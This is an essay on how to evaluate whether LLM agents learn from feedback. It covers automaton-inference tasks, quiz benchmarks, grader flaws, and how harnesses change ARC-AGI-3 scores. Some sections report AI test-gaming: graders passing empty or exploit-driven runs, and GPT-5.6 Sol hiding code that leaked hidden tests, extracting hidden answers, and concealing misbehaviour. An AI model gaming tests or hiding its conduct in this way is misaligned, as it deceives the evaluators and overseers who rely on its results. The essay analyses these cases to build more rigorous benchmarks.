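Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) present a way to separate poor exploration from poor reasoning in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*. The hidden environment in their task is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of letters, moves between a few internal states, and accepts or rejects the string. For example, one machine has two states and accepts every string that contains at least one *b*.

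The agent can make two kinds of query. It can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or it can submit a complete description of the machine. If the description is wrong, the environment returns a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects. The agent succeeds if it submits a correct description within its budget, which is twice the number of queries that the better of two classic algorithms, L* and TTT, needs for the same machine.

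Luck and memory are unlikely to explain success with this grader. The researchers drew the machines at random, and there are trillions of possible machines with eight states. A model could have learned L* or TTT in training, but it would still have to use the answers to its queries. No model made the same sequence of queries as either algorithm.

The researchers tested six models on 80 machines. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, solved 85% of the machines with four or five states. No model solved more than 25% of the machines with eight or nine states, while the classic algorithms solved all of them. On the larger machines it solved, Gemini used about 46% more queries than TTT. The three models that ran without reasoning, including GPT-5.4, solved no machine with four or more states.

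To find out why a model failed, Menaged and colleagues gave the strings it had collected to three standard programs that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If any program recovered the correct automaton, they counted a reasoning failure, because the model had enough evidence. If none did, they counted a planning failure, because the model had not collected enough.

Every model had failures of both kinds. Most of the weaker models' failures were planning failures, which made up a smaller share of the stronger models' failures. Many of the failed runs therefore needed better exploration, except those that already had enough evidence. The division is approximate because the programs use shortcuts and can miss a machine that the evidence determines. They can also pick the right machine when several fit the evidence equally well.

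The models also wasted queries on questions whose answers they could have worked out from their records. After about 60 steps, such questions made up about 20% of queries even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most consistent model. Allowing more queries made up for some of this. DeepSeek solved no machines when it had only as many queries as the better classic algorithm needed, but 55% with twice as many. Gemini gained much less from the extra queries.

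The harness may have made the task harder than necessary. It kept the queries and answers but deleted the model's reasoning after each step, so the model had to work out its theory of the machine again each time.

### A quiz that rewards staying put

Asking an agent questions is a simpler way to test its knowledge. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Task2Quiz. The agent first carries out tasks in a text adventure, such as fetching an object from a locked room. It then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box is locked. Task2Quiz has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

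A program grades the answers against the game's own data, so a fluent explanation doesn't raise the score. The program also checks the log of the agent's actions. If the agent never had a chance to learn a fact, for instance because it never entered the kitchen, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered.

| Model, with its full history in the prompt | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
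|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but had the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment. That may be true, but the marking rule could produce the same pattern, because an agent that explores less faces more questions whose correct answer is "not answerable".

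Suppose one agent sees enough to answer 90 out of 100 questions. It answers 45 of these correctly, rightly marks five of the other ten as "not answerable", and scores 50%. Another agent sees enough to answer only 40. It answers 15 of these correctly, rightly marks 45 of the other 60 as "not answerable", and scores 60%. The second agent gets the higher score even though it answered a third as many of the answerable questions correctly. An agent that never left the first room and answered "not answerable" to everything would score close to 100%.

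The rule also complicates the paper's claim that too little exploration is the main bottleneck. The four models scored between 28% and 44% on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, compared with 63% to 68% on questions about location. An agent has to try a box to learn that it is locked, but an agent that never tried it could still have earned the point by saying that it didn't know. The low scores therefore suggest that models made unsupported guesses or lost track of what they had seen. More exploration would give the models more facts to report, but might not raise their scores. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting how many facts each agent had a chance to learn, how many of those it knew, and how often it recognised that it did not know.

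### Passing without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent was supposed to look up the rules and refuse, but the grader also passed an agent that never looked anything up.

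Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can fail. An agent may be able to complete a task without the ability the task is meant to measure, or the grader may accept a wrong outcome. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found the first problem in seven and the second also in seven.

On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Its grader compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program, but the automatically generated inputs covered too few cases. This kind of test can fail badly even on a simple function, such as one common in neural networks that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns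 zero will pass.

KernelBench also left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where a program could read them and return them as its own output. Such a program would pass even a thorough comparison of outputs, so the evaluator has to keep the answers where the agent's program can't read them.

These errors are easy to look for. Before testing any model, an evaluator can run an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that gives the same answer every time. If any of them passes a task, the grader is accepting something other than the intended skill. The evaluator can also run a script that carries out the correct solution. If the script fails, the task may be impossible.

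### When the model finds the exploit

Simple agents like these won't find an exploit that takes skill. METR, which evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such runs.

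| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. Counting them as successes rewards the model for defeating the test.

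The exploit with the intermediate submissions also complicates tests of learning. If the model used information from those submissions to choose its next one, it would meet the causal definition of learning from feedback, but it would have learned about the grader instead of the task. To measure learning about the task, an evaluator has to separate the two, for example by scoring the final program on new tests that returned no feedback during the run.

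*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods, takes this approach. The tested agent cannot reach the final test data, and a separate agent computes the score with a standard program rather than the tested agent's own code. Another agent then checks the record of each run for cheating. The researchers first ran a pilot study, which exposed shortcuts they could close before the main experiment.

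### Why not grade the reasoning?

A human or another model that grades the agent's reasoning can easily reward a convincing account, because a trace can read the same whether the agent learned the rules or already knew them. A grader who knows the right answer will find a trace that names it even more convincing. Grading the reasoning therefore has this problem even if someone has to read each run for signs of cheating anyway.

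Even a fairly good judge can be wrong about most of the runs it accepts. Suppose 100 runs succeed, but only 20 of them involve learning from feedback. A judge accepts 90% of the explanations from those 20 runs, and also 30% of the explanations from the other 80, because they sound plausible. It accepts 18 runs that involve learning and 24 that don't, so only 43% of accepted runs involve learning.

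Zhu and colleagues recommend that anyone using a model as a judge first measure its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and test whether an agent can manipulate it. Agreement with people is not enough for judging whether a model learned from feedback, because a convincing trace may mislead both the people and the judge. The judge also needs to be tested on runs where an experiment has already shown whether the feedback caused the model's actions, for example by reversing the feedback and checking whether the actions changed.

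Training on the judge's scores would make the problem worse, because it would reward explanations the judge accepts, whether or not they describe what the model did. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar result. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and it counts OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning trace as a point in favour of the company's safety practices.

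Reading the record of a model's actions is safer than grading its explanations. An auditor can check the commands a model ran to find out whether it opened a file of hidden answers. The reasoning trace may help the auditor decide where to look, but the commands are better evidence of what happened.

### Checking the result and changing the rules

The most direct alternative is to check the state of the environment after the agent has finished. If the task was to move a booking to Tuesday, the grader checks the database for a Tuesday booking, so a persuasive explanation can't make a failed attempt pass.

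For such checks, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader accept every state that counts as success, since there may be several. They also recommend checking parts of the environment that the task did not involve, because an agent might move the booking but also delete someone else's. Finally, they recommend making the required state complex enough that an agent is unlikely to produce it with a trivial change. In τ-bench's impossible tasks, for example, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the required state.

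A model can reach the same final state, such as a booking in a database, by recalling a memorised solution, searching until it gets lucky or applying a rule it has learned, so checking only that state can't show which one happened. The evaluator can learn more by changing the environment in a way the model has not seen, then comparing how two copies of the model perform in it. One copy has already worked in the original environment and keeps its record of doing so, while the other starts fresh.

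Suppose only one rule of the game changes, so that the key that pushed a block right pushes it left instead. The fresh copy needs 40 actions on average to win the changed game. If the experienced copy needs 15, what it learned earlier saved it 25 actions. If it also needs 40, it probably learned nothing it could reuse. If it needs 60, its earlier experience slowed it down, perhaps because it kept acting on the old rule. Both copies have the same prior knowledge, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

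This comparison is reliable only if the change is large enough that a memorised sequence of moves won't work, but small enough that knowledge of the original game still helps. A single change also tests only part of what the model learned, so a model could pass despite misunderstanding a rule it doesn't need in the new game. The evaluator therefore needs several changes that affect different rules, and must keep them private so that developers cannot train on them.

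A model could also do badly on this test because it responds slowly when a rule changes, even though it learned the original rules well from feedback. To separate learning the rules from revising them, the evaluator can include a new layout with the original rules and have the model submit its whole plan before it sees any results. A model that succeeds on the new layout but struggles after the change knows the old rules and has trouble revising them.

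## Does the score measure the model or the software around it?

Every grader scores a model together with its harness. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one turn to the next unless the harness sends it back, so the harness limits how much the model can learn from feedback. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% with one harness and 95% with another on the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games.

### What happens between turns

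After each action, the harness adds the new screen to the model's next prompt. The prompt can also include earlier screens and actions, notes from the model's replies, and the private reasoning that came before those replies. When the history gets too long, the harness can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. It may also give the model tools, such as a place to write and run code.

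ARC Prize now reports ARC-AGI-3 results from two harnesses. Some of the table's details about the standard harness come from OpenAI, which examined it in July.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the model's replies | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Private reasoning | Deletes it after each action | Keeps it, in a form that ARC Prize can't read |
| History that grows too long | Drops the oldest messages | Summarises it |
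| Tools, such as running code | None by default | None by default |

The standard harness began dropping messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. Two hundred moves into a game, the harness had dropped roughly the first 160.

The button game shows how much a short memory can lower a score. An ideal learner with the full record averages 52.6 points in 100 presses. If the harness shows it only the latest press and result, its best strategy is to stay with a button after a payout and move on after a blank. That strategy averages about 45 points, compared with 44 for random pressing, so even an ideal learner would seem to have learned almost nothing.

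Notes can solve the problem in the button game, because a tally of payouts and blanks for each button contains everything the learner needs. Knowing what to write down is harder in an ARC-AGI-3 game. A detail that looks decorative on the first level may matter on the third, and by then the screen that showed it may be gone.

A harness can also make a model look like a better learner than it is. If the harness presses every button ten times, works out the averages and tells the model to choose the highest, even a model that never explores will find the good button fairly often, because the designers' software has explored for it. GPT-4 played the button game well with only one prompt, which gave it a milder form of this help by listing each button's average payout and hinting that the model should explore.

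### One model, three harnesses

OpenAI looked into the standard harness because Sol's scores seemed too low for a model that had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI reran the 25 public games, keeping Sol's reasoning and summarising the history. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

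Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the extra 25 points came from conclusions that Sol had reached itself and the standard harness had been discarding. OpenAI added the settings one after the other but published a score only for the two combined, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

The 95% came from Schema, a harness that does much more (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

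| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

With Schema, Sol still had to discover the rules of each game, and its weights did not change. But forming a theory and testing it before acting is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure, and Schema's designers supplied that method. Second attempts also contributed to the score, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

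Several other harnesses use similar methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public-set scores of 100.0% for Tycho, 99.9% for Retrodict and 99.0% for baseline1, which cost only $400 to run. Retrodict makes the model check each proposed rule against the recorded screens before it takes more actions.

NVIDIA (2026) also reached 100% on the public set, winning all 183 levels with Claude Opus 5 and an agent system called AVO. AVO has a permanent memory, tools, and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics chips, then connected the same agent to the games with new tools. The result is therefore better evidence of a general method than the same score from a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 would be. NVIDIA presents it as a rise from 30% to 100%, but the 30% comes from ARC Prize's test on private games, so the two figures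 don't show how much AVO added.

### When a harness helps on one game and not another

Another problem with public scores is that designers can study the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an experiment that partly avoided this. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% either way.

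*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that gains from a handcrafted harness do not carry over to unseen games. The example only partly supports that, because TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked from. The harness apparently carried over to that unseen game but not to another.

The TR87 result is more useful as evidence that Opus 4.6's original 0% was not due to an inability to read the screen or use the controls. An evaluator could find out how much of the 97.1% was due to the model by running a much weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model also scored above 90%, most of the strategy would have to be in the harness.

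Memory that lasts from one game to the next raises a similar question. *Continual-ARC* (2026) compares each harness with a copy whose memory the researchers wipe. Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through a series of tasks, then took separate tests on seen and new tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness that stored programs from earlier tasks solved 99% of the seen tasks and spent 92% less than the wiped copy. On new tasks, it spent no less than the wiped copy. The harness had accumulated answers, which an evaluator who tested only seen tasks could easily have mistaken for skill.

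Another harness, prime-agent, produced no measurable savings on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, even when the researchers asked it to store what it learned. It seemed to save about 10% on new ARC-AGI-3 games, but the saving was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### The scores on private games

ARC Prize bases its official scores on the 55 private games set aside for commercial models. The table shows how the results changed over 2026.

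| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

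The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones because ARC Prize changed the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8 and did not retest older models. The new prompt invites models to carry notes forward, as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

Opus 5's result came on 24 July. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The harness may have contributed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features of the Claude interface. The headline's comparison doesn't settle which model was better, because Sol scored 38.3% on public games and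 Opus 5 scored 30.2% on private ones.

The results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), show that the choice of harness can change how far apart two models seem to be. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapter. The standard harness makes a model depend on its own notes, so some of the larger gap may reflect how well each model writes them. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, but a model can be poor at it and still be good at learning rules.

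### Small open models in the contest

ARC Prize also runs a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, where systems play hidden games with limited hardware and no internet access. The best contest systems score below the best commercial models, but outsiders can examine how the contest systems work. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize of the year to Tufa Labs for The Duck, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python programs. Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

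*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, based on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries by their results on hidden games. The run took nine hours on a single graphics card. The agent tests ideas about a game's rules by trying a few actions at a time. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which it can still read after older messages have left its context.

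The test games don't change the model's weights, so anything the agent learns during a game must be stored in its context or its files. An evaluator could therefore delete the files halfway through a game, or replace a confirmed rule with its opposite, and see what the agent does next.

The system could still have learned a lot about such games before the test. After six hours, one of the submissions Frieder selected for ARC-AGI-3 switches to weights trained by reinforcement learning. The software records the agent's trajectories for this kind of training, and those presumably include similar games.

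### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. With the standard harness, more effort usually helped, presumably because Astra had to reconstruct its theory of the game before each move. The standard run also cost more at maximum effort, $26,098 compared with $17,332 for the adapter run.

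In the no-reasoning row, Astra still scored 61.5 points higher with the adapter, even though there should have been little private reasoning for the adapter to keep. A fuller history of the game may therefore explain much of the gain. This is only a guess, because switching off reasoning may not remove all of the model's reasoning.

Astra also scored 18 points higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort in the standard harness. Without private reasoning, a model may do more of its thinking in its replies, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance could have contributed, though the difference is large for an average over 55 games.

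Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the title overstates the harness's role, because Astra also outscored Sol with the standard harness, by 62.7% to 7.8% on private games. With its reasoning kept and its history summarised, Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on private ones. The non-standard harness raised Astra's score a lot, but only because Astra was already good enough to benefit from it.

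### Which settings are fair?

ARC Prize originally held that official scores should involve no harness. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task, and compares a model taking the test to a person walking into a testing centre for the first time. Every model therefore got the same short prompt and no tools.

OpenAI replied that this set-up also reflects choices about settings. Some software has to determine the model's next input, and ARC Prize's software deleted reasoning that OpenAI's models are trained to keep. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that people use in ChatGPT and Codex.

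François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, then ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reported. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its API customers can use. He acknowledged that companies would then be tested under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

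Chollet's line seems about right for judging whether a model can learn. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no person had. Tools for running code give the model an advantage, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The adapter is the closest of these set-ups to the human test. A low score with the standard harness is weak evidence that a model can't learn.

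However, the standard harness is better for some experiments. It sends the model only text that an evaluator can read and edit, so the evaluator can swap two results in the record and see whether the next action changes. With the adapter, the hidden reasoning may still refer to the original results after the swap. An evaluator could avoid this problem by pausing a run and continuing it in two versions of the game, one of which reverses the effect of a key.

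### Did Astra learn the games?

There is strong evidence that Astra adapted. It scored 99.9% across 55 private games, losing less than a tenth of one game's credit in total. In its run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Blind search can't explain such low action counts, since the best search program in the 2025 preview contest needed more than 14,000 actions per level.

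The programs Astra wrote also suggest that it learned as it played. ARC Prize tested it separately with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra started with a program to find its way through the maze. It later added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what it saw. A model that already knew the game would have had less reason to start with a program that ignored the guards.

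A model is unlikely to have memorised the private games. ARC Prize forbids the companies whose models it tests from retaining them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It also monitors the difference between public and private scores, but it is unclear what difference to expect, because its testing policy describes the public games as harder and *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier. Early results fit the second description, since Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the private ones. The comparison reveals little once a model scores close to 100% on both.

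Astra's low action counts in ARC-AGI-3 are hard to interpret because nobody has worked out how few actions an ideal learner would need. Astra may have learned unusually fast, or it may have already known what such games tend to be like, perhaps from training on similar ones.

Near-perfect play is also weak evidence of learning in other settings. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. A single observation can answer a question in these games, but even 40 presses may not be enough in the button game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is impressed by Astra's symbolic models of the games but considers their robustness the key unanswered question.

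### A test for training on similar games

OpenAI could answer part of the question by disclosing whether it trained Astra on games like these. Outside testers would need two new sets of private games, matched so that first-time human players need about the same number of actions in both. One set would resemble ARC-AGI-3, with keys that push, rotate or match shapes on a grid. The other would have a different kind of display and rules that a developer would be unlikely to include in lookalike games, such as a key whose effect depends on what the player did three moves earlier.

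Suppose people need 40 actions per level in both sets. If Astra needs about 20 in both, familiarity with ARC-like games explains little of its efficiency. If it needs 20 in the familiar set and 80 in the unusual one, that familiarity may explain much of its efficiency in the familiar set.

The evaluator should also run both sets with the rules stated in words, to check that the unusual games aren't harder for a model to read or plan in. The evaluator has to use the score from the first run, because the games could leak afterwards.

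An experiment on an open model could show how large an effect such training can have. Frieder's system would suit this experiment because it can run the same harness with different weights. Researchers could train one copy of the model on lookalike games and another on unrelated tasks for the same length of time, then test both on the two new sets. If the lookalike training helped only on the familiar set, a score from ARC-AGI-3 alone would be a poor guide to how well a model learns unfamiliar rules.
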